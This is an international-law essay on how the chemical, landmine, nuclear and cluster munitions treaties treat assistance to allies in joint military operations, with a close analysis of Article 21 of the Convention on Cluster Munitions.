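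Jones then asked directly about British policy on joint operations "where riot control agents are used". Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, answered on 13 March. According to Hansard, he said that British forces would comply with the convention and that the government expected other parties to "likewise comply with their obligations". He did not say what British forces would do if an ally used the agents in a way Britain considered unlawful. *Use Of Toxic Gas In Military Action Against Iraq* (Barrett, 2003), a parliamentary motion of the same day, asserted that Britain already had a policy of keeping its troops out of such operations. The motion came from a backbencher, and Ingram's answer did not confirm that this policy existed.

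Ministers do not seem to have pressed Washington on the matter. Hansard for 13 March records that Hoon replied "None" when asked what representations he had made to the Americans about British policy on these agents. On 3 April, after the invasion had begun, O'Brien gave the same answer about the deployment of CS gas and pepper spray to the Gulf. Hansard also records him saying that the Americans had not notified him of any plan to deploy CS there.

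At a press conference on 27 March, Hoon had already ruled out British use of "non-lethal chemical weapons" in any military operation. On 23 April, a Pentagon spokesman confirmed that President George W. Bush had given American forces in Iraq permission to use these agents in certain cases, for example against civilian rioters. The Arms Control Association reported the authorisation but did not report any use.

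These statements settled what British soldiers could do themselves. Ingram repeated the policy in Hansard that November, saying that British forces would carry and use such agents only for law enforcement and for protective purposes related to chemical weapons. None of the statements settled whether British forces could transport, supply or plan for an American unit that used the agents in combat.

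Suppose a British helicopter crew had flown CS grenades to an American unit, knowing that it planned to clear a cave like the one Rumsfeld described. On Herby and Perry Robinson's reading, the Americans would have used a riot control agent as a method of warfare, and the crew would have assisted them. On the Pentagon's reading, there would have been no prohibited activity to assist. Because the United States is a party, a breach by its forces would also have made Article 16 applicable, whereas that article does not cover help with a non-party's lawful use of cluster munitions. Britain could hardly have claimed not to know of the risk, given Rumsfeld's public testimony and Clarke's letter to a British newspaper. It would also have had a weak defence in saying that it expected its allies to obey the treaty, since they had announced that they interpreted it differently.

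### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, the US State Department accused Russia of breaking the same rule by using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent, according to Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot count as a riot control agent. The charge does not contradict the American position of 2003, because the exceptions in the executive order do not cover attacking enemy troops with gas.

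Recent official accusations have mostly concerned a state's own use or development of chemical weapons. Shampaine (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*, the American statement to the OPCW's Executive Council that July, named three states, all of them parties:

- **Russia**, for using chloropicrin and other chemical munitions in Ukraine. Shampaine relied on repeated OPCW findings of chemical agents in munitions from the front line.
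- **Sudan**, for using chemical weapons. She cited an American determination without setting out the evidence behind it.
- **Iran**, for developing pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive purposes. She cited leaked Iranian documents.

Shampaine did not accuse any of the three of helping another state. She came closest on Syria, when she said that some parties had tried to "amplify the Assad regime's implausible denials", but she did not call this a breach of the assistance ban. The 2014 commentary on the convention counts help with concealment as assistance, but repeating a denial in a meeting is much weaker than hiding evidence or obstructing inspectors.

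*U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that further American sanctions on Sudan took effect on 20 July 2026, including a ban on flights to and from the United States by Sudan's state-owned airlines. Sudan denies using chemical weapons. Its delegation said at the OPCW's annual conference in November that a national committee had begun to verify the claims, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

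The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, cites a Dutch and German intelligence conclusion that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons. It also cites more than 10,000 breaches reported by Ukraine. Britain urged the OPCW to identify the perpetrators as well as confirm violations. Identifying them would also matter for any charge of assistance, because an accuser would have to show that a third state's money, chemicals or equipment had helped those who carried out the attacks.

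## Landmines and nuclear weapons: bans without a joint-operations clause

The United States kept anti-personnel mines and led many of the operations its allies expected to join, so parties to the Ottawa convention could not assume that their allies had no mines. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can usually make that assumption about chemical weapons. The Ottawa convention bans assistance "in any way" and does not mention joint operations. Article 19 forbids reservations, so no state could join and opt out of the assistance ban. Several states instead declared what they took the ban to mean.

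### "Mere participation"

Canada declared that "mere participation" by its forces alongside a non-party that uses mines "would not, by itself, be considered to be assistance". The declaration covers only operations that have United Nations approval or otherwise comply with international law. The table compares Canada's position with four others, using declarations and later statements that Human Rights Watch collected in 2009.

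| State | What it protects | What it still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | "Mere participation" in operations, exercises or other military activity | Using mines, requesting them, planning for their use, agreeing to let a combined force use them |
| Australia | Participation in the same activities, and "indirect support" such as guarding a non-party's personnel | Physically taking part in a banned act, requesting one, or using threats or incentives to obtain one |
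| United Kingdom | "Mere participation in the planning or execution of operations" | Planning or training with others for mine use, requesting mines, guarding or transporting them, agreeing to rules or plans that permit them |
| Czech Republic | The same as the United Kingdom | Planning or carrying out activities related to mine use |
| Serbia and Montenegro | "Mere participation in the planning or conduct of operations" | Nothing specified |

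The words "by itself" limit Canada's declaration. Under it, serving in the same operation as a mine-user is not assistance, but doing something further, such as asking for a minefield, may be. Serbia and Montenegro declared more broadly that participation "does not in any way imply" assistance. Read literally, that could exempt a staff officer who helps to plan a minefield. Britain's wording also mentions planning, but its Ministry of Defence later ruled out planning with others for the use of mines. A British officer could therefore work on the campaign plan but not on the part about mines.

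Most of the limits in the right-hand column come from policy statements, which a government can change more easily than a declaration it made when it joined the treaty. Australia is an exception because its declaration defines the three verbs.

Canada's limits come mainly from instructions that the Chief of the Defence Staff issued to all personnel in 1998. Canadians could join a combined force, but could not request mines "even indirectly". Canada would not agree to rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) that let the combined force use mines. Canadian staff officers could work on multinational plans as long as they took no part in planning for mines. A force under Canadian command would not use mines, and Canadians who helped use them under a foreign commander would face criminal prosecution at home.

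The instructions left the ally free to use mines "for their own national purposes". This let the two armies keep working together, but the distinction is hard to maintain in the field, because a minefield that American troops lay under their own national rules may also protect the Canadians camped behind it.

### Guarding the engineers, sheltering behind the mines

Suppose an allied platoon guards American engineers while they lay mines in front of a position the two share, then shelters behind the minefield. Governments disagreed about whether each act was allowed.

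Australia's declaration allows the platoon to guard the engineers, but New Zealand told other parties in 2003 that providing cover for forces laying mines would be active assistance. Britain also ruled out providing security for mines. Australia's practice may have been stricter than its declaration. In April 2003 its embassy told the United States that Australian forces would not take part in "planning or implementation of activities related to anti-personnel mine use", which arguably includes guarding the engineers.

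Norway allowed its troops to take cover behind an existing minefield but not to strengthen or renew it. New Zealand also accepted incidental benefit from mines, saying a small country could not avoid it when its troops served under foreign command. Britain and Portugal said their forces would not benefit from mines. Brazil considered the whole operation illegal if an ally's mines were of "direct military benefit" to a state party, even if its own soldiers had no role in laying them. Brazil warned that a narrower reading would leave "a serious and unfortunate loophole".

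Whether a party benefits from mines is a poor test of whether it assisted in laying them. A soldier who shelters behind an existing minefield has not helped to lay it. Brazil's argument is more persuasive where the party knew beforehand that mines would protect its troops and planned around them. Its reliance could then encourage the ally to lay the mines, and the treaty bans encouragement as well as assistance.

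The International Campaign to Ban Landmines doubted that parties should join such operations at all. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Military Operations (Article 1)* (2004) records that the campaign asked governments to adopt a policy of staying out of joint operations with any state that "intends to plan for, train with, or use" the mines. The campaign was recommending a policy, whereas Brazil was making a claim about the law. Either position would have restricted work with American forces much more than the "mere participation" position did.

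Sweden and South Africa took positions in between. Sweden thought that joining a mission in which another participant used mines could violate the spirit of the convention unless Sweden had done everything to prevent their use. South Africa said it would join operations with non-parties but must withdraw or take other appropriate action if a contravention occurred.

### The common understanding that failed

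In September 2003, the parties' annual meeting in Bangkok called on them to develop shared understandings of several articles, including Article 1, before the convention's First Review Conference in late 2004. The following February, Human Rights Watch compiled six elements from governments' own statements and offered them as a draft. Parties in joint operations with non-parties should not:

- take part in planning for the use of mines
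- train others to use them
- take part in operations that intentionally derive direct military benefit from them
- agree to rules of engagement or operational plans that permit them
- request others to use them
- provide security or transport for them

The Netherlands circulated its own proposal that year, with many of the same points. On 21 June, Mexico and the Netherlands, which chaired the committee responsible for the subject, introduced an informal paper based on the Dutch text. According to Human Rights Watch's *Assisting in Any Activity Prohibited by the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2006), Estonia found both versions acceptable, but "a number of States Parties remained opposed".

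Japan objected that the proposed clarifications amounted to new rules and would deter some countries from joining. It considered "a certain degree of abstraction" indispensable if states in different circumstances were to share one treaty. Germany saw "no merit in defining behavior which it knows it cannot live up to". It was concerned that agreements on allied troops stationed in Germany might require it to protect or maintain the troops' transport and storage sites. Both countries had also said that American mines on their soil were outside their jurisdiction or control. A ban on providing security for mines therefore threatened existing basing arrangements as well as possible future campaigns.

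The Review Conference in Nairobi adopted no common understanding of assistance. Its action plan for 2005 to 2009 committed the parties only to "exchange views and share their experiences in a cooperative and informal manner".

The failure matters legally because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account an agreement among the parties about what a treaty means, or later practice that establishes such an agreement. A text adopted in Nairobi would probably have counted as such an agreement. Statements by some of the parties, several of which contradict each other, are much weaker evidence.

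Governments did continue to state their positions. The number that had declared they would not take part in planning or carrying out activities related to mine use in joint operations rose from 32 in February 2004 to 41 in May 2006. It had reached 43 by February 2008, as reported in Human Rights Watch's *A Prohibition on Assistance in a Future Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions* (2008). By then the six elements had become seven acts that, on its account, parties generally though informally understood to be forbidden:

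- planning for the use of mines
- agreeing to rules of engagement that permit their use
- accepting orders to use them
- requesting others to use them
- knowingly deriving military benefit from others' use of them
- training others to use them
- providing security, storage or transport for them

The 2004 draft covered only direct benefit that a party intentionally derived, but the later list was stricter and covered any military benefit that a party knowingly derived.

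The evidence for a general understanding is uneven. The 43 states were fewer than a third of the parties, although they included most of those likely to fight alongside American forces. In the 2009 figures, eight of the 43, including Australia, Britain and Canada, thought only "active" or "direct" assistance was forbidden, and they did not agree on what those words meant. The same figures record only six states that refused rules of engagement permitting mines or orders to use them, and four that rejected operations from which their forces would directly benefit. Of the items on the list, the ban on planning for mine use has the strongest support and the ban on benefiting from mines has the weakest, since Norway and New Zealand openly allowed some benefit.

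These policies were also rarely tested in war. In the years when governments made these statements, American forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The disagreements may matter more now that Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the convention but still host allied troops.

### The same words in the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, repeats the Ottawa formula in Article 1(1)(e) but has no article on joint operations. The acts it bans include developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as allowing another state's nuclear weapons on a party's territory.

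The formula includes the words "in any way", which the cluster munitions convention lacks. Casey-Maslen (2018), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, writes that negotiators left them out of that convention because several NATO members wanted to be able to plan the use of cluster munitions jointly with the United States, though the convention's drafting history gives little sign that those governments thought the omission protected them.

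The negotiators of the nuclear ban discussed military cooperation without writing a rule on it. According to the ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, Switzerland told the conference on 16 June 2017 that the assistance clause would not forbid military cooperation with non-parties, even those that "might engage for their part" in banned activities. The Netherlands asked for definitions of "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and Singapore complained that the provision was "not clear". Sweden proposed inserting "intentionally" before "assist", but other states did not accept the change. The ICRC infers from this that most of them did not want to limit the ban to intentional help.

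That inference is reasonable, though states can reject an amendment for many reasons. Austria's position also shifted. During the talks, its delegate asked what assistance was if not "knowingly to allow transit", which suggests knowledge is enough. In May 2018, a senior Austrian diplomat wrote that the clause refers to measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities, which sounds closer to requiring intent. The ICRC thinks knowledge is enough if the state is aware, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that its conduct could contribute significantly to the banned activity.

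### Can a party stay in a nuclear alliance?

An alliance can fight without landmines, and no NATO strategy treats them as essential to members' security. Nuclear weapons have a much larger role. NATO leaders declared in 2024 that nuclear deterrence "is the cornerstone of Alliance security", and the alliance's non-nuclear members endorsed that statement. States that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence are often called umbrella states. For them, the word "encourage" matters more in the nuclear ban than in the Ottawa convention, because a government can breach the ban on encouragement by signing a communiqué, even if it provides no military support.

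Supporters of the treaty argue that membership of NATO is lawful for a party but that reliance on the umbrella is not. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The treaty forbids possessing nuclear weapons and encouraging anyone else to possess them.
2. NATO's strategic documents endorse the nuclear weapons of its American, British and French members, so a party that went on endorsing those documents would be encouraging possession.
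3. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created the alliance and contains its mutual defence commitment, does not mention nuclear weapons. The strategic documents are political statements.
4. A member can therefore reject the nuclear passages and remain in the alliance.

Casey-Maslen adds that NATO members have long attached footnotes or interpretive statements to alliance texts. In 2018 he thought a new party would have to disavow the nuclear umbrella openly. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), which he edited, is more lenient about past endorsements. It treats signing and ratifying the ban as enough to bring a NATO member into compliance, provided the state does not endorse such language again. It also supplies a model footnote saying that "State X" does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons "on its behalf".

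Harvard Law School's human rights clinic reached the same conclusion in 2018: a party must renounce the nuclear umbrella but may stay in the alliance. Austria agreed that the "mere fact of belonging to a military alliance" with nuclear-armed states is not a breach, nor is taking part in manoeuvres with them, as long as the party does not actively support the deployment of nuclear weapons. Austria's wording resembles that of the landmine declarations, but Austria used it to argue that the ban is compatible with alliances, while Canada and Britain had used theirs to protect their own troops.

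The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, voted against the treaty and called it "incompatible" with its NATO obligations. The United States had warned its allies in a 2016 paper that a ban could "delegitimize the concept of nuclear deterrence". According to the paper, a NATO member that joined the treaty might have to repudiate American promises to defend it with nuclear weapons, and might feel obliged to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO. Casey-Maslen accepts that a party would have to repudiate the promises but rejects the claim about blocking cooperation, because a party must refrain from helping but need not stop its allies from cooperating with each other.

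The treaty's supporters have the better legal argument. NATO membership does not require even a seat in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, since France has none. The Dutch objection applies most strongly to the Netherlands itself, because American nuclear bombs are stationed there and Dutch aircraft have a role in delivering them. Both arrangements would have to end if the country joined the ban. Supporters may underestimate the political difficulty for other allies. No NATO member has tried to join the ban and stay in the alliance, so nobody knows how the United States would respond to a footnote dissenting from NATO's nuclear policy.

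Some parties to the nuclear ban have nuclear-armed allies. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia. That alliance has never formally adopted a nuclear role, and Kazakhstan had already promised in a 2006 regional treaty not to assist or encourage nuclear weapons programmes. The Philippines, also a party to the ban, has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Neither country belongs to an alliance that describes nuclear deterrence as its cornerstone.

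### Compliance with the nuclear ban

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that supports the treaty, found that no party breached the assistance ban in 2025. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor had found that one party, Kazakhstan, breached it in 2024. The 2026 edition notes that no Russian intercontinental missile appears to have landed at Kazakhstan's Sary Shagan test site in 2025. Kazakhstan's breach therefore involved a missile range on its territory, not fighting beside an ally.

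The same researchers assess non-parties to show what each would have to change if it joined. They judged the conduct of 38 non-parties, including all 33 umbrella states, incompatible with the assistance ban in 2025. None of the 38 broke an obligation under the treaty.

| Conduct in 2025 | Umbrella states, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Endorsing policies that support nuclear possession | 33 |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 |
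| Providing capabilities for a nuclear posture | 15 |
| Joining nuclear strike exercises or demonstrations | 13 |
| Giving nuclear forces logistical or technical support | 6 |

The figure for nuclear planning is less certain than it looks. Norwegian People's Aid counts most NATO members because they sit in the Nuclear Planning Group. It also counts Australia, though it acknowledges that Australia holds no formal consultations on nuclear planning with the United States. It counts Belarus too, which appears to have no such arrangement with Russia.

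Conventional support for nuclear missions is harder to judge, and it resembles the case of the tanker crew and the cluster bombs. Conventional aircraft may escort the strike aircraft, refuel them or suppress enemy air defences. In October 2025, some 70 aircraft from 14 countries took part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear strike exercise. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden apparently sent conventional aircraft. The researchers treat joining the exercise as encouraging the possession of nuclear weapons. In their view, whether conventional support also counts as assistance depends on how significant it is.

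The researchers were more cautious about bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. On 14 March 2025, Norwegian F-35 fighters escorted an American B-52 over Oslo. Because outsiders could not tell whether such flights demonstrated nuclear or conventional power, the researchers did not count any joint exercise with strategic bombers as a clear conflict with the ban. They would also generally let parties host or service such aircraft unless the mission was clearly nuclear. This rule is workable, but it gives states a reason to keep an aircraft's mission secret.

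The treaty's first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 75 parties and 26 signatories, with 46 states attending as observers. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the parties' rejection of "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and mentions no finding about assistance.

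The declaration goes further than the treaty's text, which does not mention deterrence. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Compliance and compatibility with the prohibitions of the TPNW* explains that the treaty bans particular acts that states perform to deter, such as possessing or hosting nuclear weapons. A NATO government considering joining the treaty would still have to work out for itself which exercises and committees it must leave.

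### What silence achieved and what it cost

The Ottawa convention has no clause on joint operations, yet more NATO members joined it than joined the cluster munitions convention, which has one. The comparison is imperfect because some American allies stayed out of the cluster munitions convention to keep those weapons. Even so, it is evidence against the claim that allies will join a weapons ban only if the text expressly protects joint operations.

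Because the convention has no clause on joint operations, governments could also adopt stricter rules than their declarations required. Britain's declaration protected participation in planning, but its later policy ruled out planning for mine use, as well as training, requests and transport. If the convention had listed permitted acts, military lawyers would have had less reason to develop such limits.

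Conflicting national rules mainly burdened the soldiers and commanders who had to follow them. An Australian and a New Zealander in the same coalition could get opposite answers on whether they were allowed to guard the same engineers. The parties also never agreed on a meaning of the clause that they could hold each other to, and Germany and Japan could block a common text without having to defend a different interpretation.

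Omitting a joint-operations clause has helped the nuclear ban less than the landmine ban, and none of the 33 umbrella states has joined the nuclear ban. Adding a clause that permits ordinary joint operations would probably not change that, since most of the treaty's supporters already accept such operations. The umbrella states object to giving up nuclear deterrence, and a clause that let them keep it would defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

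In February 2008, as the United States lobbied governments over the planned cluster munitions treaty, Human Rights Watch argued that experience with the landmine ban showed how to handle joint operations "without fracturing alliances". It urged negotiators to leave the ban on assistance largely unchanged and record a common understanding of it alongside the treaty. Several American allies wanted protection for joint operations in the treaty text, and they obtained it in Dublin that May as Article 21.

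## Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention and its two readings

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires parties to promote the treaty among non-parties and lets them fight alongside those states. Governments disagree about how much of the ban on assistance still applies during these joint operations. On the permissive reading, Article 21 overrides the ban, except for the acts the article lists. On the restrictive reading, a party may join the operation, but the ban still governs everything its forces do there.

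### What the four paragraphs require

Under paragraph 1, each party must encourage non-parties to join, with the goal of bringing in every state. The duty applies even to states with which the party has no military ties.

Paragraph 2 also requires a party to notify the non-parties it works with of its obligations under the convention, promote the convention's norms, and "make its best efforts to discourage" non-parties from using cluster munitions. The duty to discourage covers only use, so a party that urges an ally not to use the weapon but stays silent when the ally buys more has complied with that duty, though it has done little to promote the norms.

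Agule and colleagues compared the convention with six earlier weapons treaties, which all ban assistance but contain no duties like these. The researchers interpret "best efforts" strictly, as requiring a party to find out whether and how its ally intends to use cluster munitions and to object at every stage of planning, if necessary by withholding help. Human Rights Watch wants parties to notify their allies at both the political and the military level, and to repeat the message before an operation, during planning and once fighting has begun. The treaty does not state any of this explicitly, but a diplomatic note is unlikely to influence the officers who choose the bombs if it never reaches the air headquarters.

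Under paragraph 3, parties, their military personnel and their nationals may "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". They may do so notwithstanding "the provisions of Article 1" and "in accordance with international law".

Paragraph 4 limits the permission. Nothing in paragraph 3 authorises a party:

- to develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions
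- to "itself" stockpile or transfer them
- to "itself" use them
- to "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control"

The last item forbids very little. It would not stop a ground commander from a state party from asking an allied air force for cluster munitions by name, because the ally loads its own aircraft and can refuse, so the commander does not have exclusive control over the choice. The rule would apply if the commander were in charge of an allied artillery battery and alone decided which shells it fired. Even then, a request for "something that will cover the whole hillside" might not count as express. Whether the convention forbids other requests depends on whether the ban on encouraging and inducing still applies, and the two readings differ on that.

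### How the article was negotiated

Norway and several like-minded countries began the negotiations in late 2006, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition. The drafts included the assistance ban from 2007, but Article 21 appeared only in the final stage. Pressure for it became visible in Wellington in February 2008, when 12 governments circulated a joint paper on what the draft would mean for international operations. Agule and colleagues list them as Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Eight were then NATO members, and all 12 except Finland later joined the convention.

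Their main concern was the United States, which had used cluster munitions in several conflicts. Corsi and Rogers report that these governments feared their soldiers could face criminal charges for ordinary work alongside American forces. Japan's proposal to narrow the assistance clause and Britain's proposal to delete it both failed.

Many other states and the campaign wanted no article on joint operations, following the Ottawa model. Mali argued against including Article 21, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *cluster munition ban policy* profile of the country. Corsi and Rogers suggested that governments could record their understanding of "assist" in the conference's official history, make national declarations and write definitions into their own laws. American allies replied that the Ottawa precedent did not fit, because non-parties were more likely to use cluster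 munitions than landmines. They had a point, since the Ottawa parties seldom had to apply their declarations in combat.

The final text left the assistance ban in Article 1 unchanged and added Article 21. The ICRC's September 2012 position paper *Interoperability and National Legislation* describes this clarification as critical for a limited number of states to support, sign and eventually ratify the convention.

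Governments left Dublin with incompatible accounts of what they had agreed. When the conference adopted the text on 30 May 2008, Iceland said that paragraph 3 did not free parties from "their specific obligations" during joint operations, and Norway said that the article "does not create loopholes". But in June 2011 Canada told a meeting of the parties that it had accepted the text on the understanding that paragraph 4 "expressly and fully delineates" what is forbidden in joint operations.

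Earl Turcotte, Canada's chief negotiator, did not share that view. He resigned in March 2011 over his government's plans for putting Article 21 into Canadian law, which he thought would let Canada "aid and abet" the continued use of cluster bombs. His resignation weakens the claim that everyone on the Canadian side in 2008 understood paragraph 4 as a complete list.

### American pressure from outside the talks

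The United States did not take part in the negotiations, but it lobbied governments that did. Some of the evidence comes from State Department cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. In a September 2011 fact sheet, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaign's research arm, counted 57 cables from 24 locations on American concerns about the treaty. It concluded that Washington had worked to influence the outcome on interoperability.

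Two of the cables concern the meaning of Article 21 after its adoption. In June 2008, a senior Japanese official apparently told American diplomats that Japan interpreted the convention as allowing the two countries to go on cooperating and conducting operations that involved American-owned cluster munitions. On 29 December, in a message for the Afghan government, the State Department interpreted "military cooperation and operations" as covering all preparations for future operations, as well as transit, storage and even use of cluster munitions on a party's territory.

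The cables are good evidence of what the US government wanted and told its partners, but weaker evidence of what those partners believed, because they contain American summaries of private conversations. The two cables do not show that American officials wrote any part of Article 21.

A treaty's meaning depends on its text and on what its parties have agreed. The United States is not a party, so its interpretation has no legal weight of its own. It matters politically because an ally that adopts the restrictive reading has to tell American commanders which tasks its forces will refuse.

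### The permissive reading

In legal drafting, "notwithstanding" means "in spite of" and shows which of two conflicting rules prevails. Article 1 bans assistance as well as use, production and stockpiling, and the opening words of paragraph 3 do not distinguish between these bans. On the permissive reading, the permission to cooperate therefore overrides all of Article 1, and paragraph 4 then restores some of the bans.

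In March 2010, Dutch ministers told their parliament that paragraph 3 is an exception to Article 1, and that paragraph 4 is an exception to paragraph 3. They added that a party must still respect "the core of the treaty", which is one reason the Dutch position does not fully match either reading.

The list of acts in paragraph 4 supports this argument because it restores the bans on developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapon, but not the ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing others. The only item concerning an ally's use is the narrow rule on express requests. If the whole assistance ban still applied, that rule would be unnecessary, because asking an ally to use cluster munitions would already be banned as encouragement. The word "itself" also suggests that the drafters were distinguishing a party's own stockpiling and use from its help with another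 state's.

Paragraph 3 would also achieve little on the restrictive reading. Lawyers generally try to interpret a treaty so that each provision has some effect. The parties to the Ottawa convention had already accepted that "mere participation" in a joint operation was not assistance. If paragraph 3 permits nothing more, the governments that fought for it in Dublin gained only a restatement of that rule.

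According to Agule and colleagues, some of those governments told Human Rights Watch informally that even deliberate assistance with the use, transfer or stockpiling of cluster munitions was lawful during joint operations.

### The restrictive reading

Supporters of the restrictive reading start from Article 1, in which each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to commit the prohibited acts, which include helping others commit them. They argue that this ban still applies during joint operations. Article 21(3) allows a party to cooperate with a state that "might" use cluster munitions. On this view, it protects the party from blame for the cooperation itself but gives it no right to help with a particular strike. A staff officer who plans an attack with cluster munitions falls outside the provision, because the ally's use of them is then planned and no longer just a possibility.

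They also rely on the duty to discourage in paragraph 2. Agule and colleagues argue that one article cannot sensibly require a party to discourage the use of a weapon and also allow it to encourage that use. In March 2009, Ireland, which hosted and presided over the Dublin conference, applied the same reasoning to assistance, saying that deliberate help with a prohibited act would be inconsistent with a party's duty to make its best efforts to discourage use. Ireland also argued that good faith prevents a party from arranging for a non-party to do what the party may not do itself.

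On this reading, the list in paragraph 4 consists of examples. The wording allows for that, since the paragraph states what paragraph 3 does not authorise but does not say that everything else is permitted. Besides assistance, the list omits the word "retain", although Article 1 forbids a party to retain cluster munitions as well as to stockpile them. It would be absurd to conclude from this omission that a party may retain them during a joint operation.

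The final argument rests on the convention's purpose: in the preamble, the parties say they are determined to end "for all time" the suffering that cluster munitions cause. If paragraph 4 were a complete list, a party could guard an ally's cluster munitions, carry them to the front, refuel the vehicles transporting them and pick out the targets. Human Rights Watch compares this to loading and aiming a gun for someone else to fire.

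### Applying the Vienna Convention

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement among the parties. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the drafting history to confirm the meaning, or to settle it if the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

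The ordinary meaning of the text better supports the permissive reading. Planning a strike with an ally is plainly "military cooperation", and "notwithstanding" is a strong word. Paragraph 4 also makes more sense if paragraph 3 would otherwise permit some acts that Article 1 bans.

The permissive reading is weakest on paragraph 2, which requires a party to make its best efforts to discourage an ally outside the treaty from using cluster munitions. If the ban on encouragement lapses, the party may also urge a reluctant ally to use them, provided the ally keeps some say in the choice. The party cannot do both, so the permissive reading fails for encouragement and inducement.

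The conflict is less direct for assistance. A government could argue against a cluster munition strike, lose the argument and refuel the bomber anyway. Ireland's point is still persuasive. If the government could have refused to provide the fuel but did not, it is hard to see how it made its best efforts.

The restrictive reading is hard to reconcile with the drafters' use of "notwithstanding" and their decision to limit the last item in paragraph 4 to cases of "exclusive control". Its supporters also rely too heavily on the convention's purpose. The convention aims to attract every state as well as to end the use of the weapon, and the drafters included Article 21 partly so that certain states would join. An interpreter cannot consider only the purpose that favours a broad ban.

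Human Rights Watch also argues, less convincingly, that the phrase "in accordance with international law" brings in the Vienna Convention, which requires reading a treaty in line with its purpose. But the Vienna rules apply to the cluster munitions convention anyway, and supporters of the permissive reading can rely on them too. A more natural interpretation is that joint operations must themselves be lawful, for example by respecting the general ban on indiscriminate attacks.

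Ireland offered a way to reconcile the two provisions when it explained its own legislation. It said the exemption for joint operations protects people whose help is "unintended or inadvertent" or has "only a remote or indirect relationship" to the prohibited act. If Article 21 is read the same way, the word "notwithstanding" in paragraph 3 still has an effect. No treaty had defined "assist" by 2008, so a soldier who ran a fuel depot or passed on coordinates had reason to worry about prosecution. On this reading, paragraph 3 removes that worry, but deliberate help with a known use of cluster munitions remains forbidden.

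The drafting history fits this version better than either extreme. According to Agule and colleagues, the states that wanted Article 21 said that without it they could not keep working with their allies, and that soldiers who helped by accident might be unfairly prosecuted. They did not publicly ask for a right to help deliberately. The statements that Iceland, Norway and Canada made about the text are less useful, because they contradict each other and the other parties did not adopt any of them.

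Ireland's approach does not explain the "exclusive control" condition, and its supporters can say only that the drafters chose a poor example. Ireland's approach is still the best available interpretation, because the permissive reading leaves paragraph 2 with little effect and the strictest version of the restrictive reading does the same to paragraph 3.

For the air campaign described earlier, it is fairly clear that a party may fill its ally's main fuel depot, but a tanker crew may not refuel a bomber it knows is carrying cluster munitions. An intelligence officer may report the position of an enemy battery if he or she doesn't know which munition the ally will choose. A commander may not ask for cluster munitions by name, regardless of who controls the choice.

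### The Red Cross and campaign lists

The ICRC insists that states must read the four paragraphs of Article 21 together. It accepts that a party may become "associated with" the use of cluster munitions through its role in a joint operation. But it considers some acts inconsistent with the convention's purpose and with the duty to discourage use, and its 2012 paper lists five of them.

The campaign's six-entry list appears in the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, which Mary Wareham delivered at the parties' annual meeting in 2024. The table compares the six entries with the permissive reading in its full form and with the Red Cross list. Both lists are open-ended, so the Red Cross does not necessarily accept an act that is missing from its list.

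| The campaign's example of prohibited assistance | Permissive reading | On the Red Cross list? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding, storing or transporting a non-party's cluster munitions | Allowed | Transporting them, and allowing stockpiles on the party's territory |
| Agreeing to rules of engagement that let a non-party use them | Allowed | No |
| Accepting a non-party's order to use them | Forbidden | No |
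| Asking a non-party to use them | Forbidden only if the request is express and the party has exclusive control of the choice | Yes, and also ordering their use |
| Taking part in planning for a non-party's use | Allowed | No |
| Training others to use them | Allowed | Yes |

The two camps agree on one of the six cases. A soldier who fires cluster munitions on an ally's order has used them, and paragraph 4 rules that out under either reading.

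The Red Cross list excludes an officer who merely passes an order down a chain of command. This is sensible in a multinational headquarters, where a communications officer may relay dozens of orders without any power to change them. It is harder to justify for a senior officer who knows what the order will do and could refuse to send it on.

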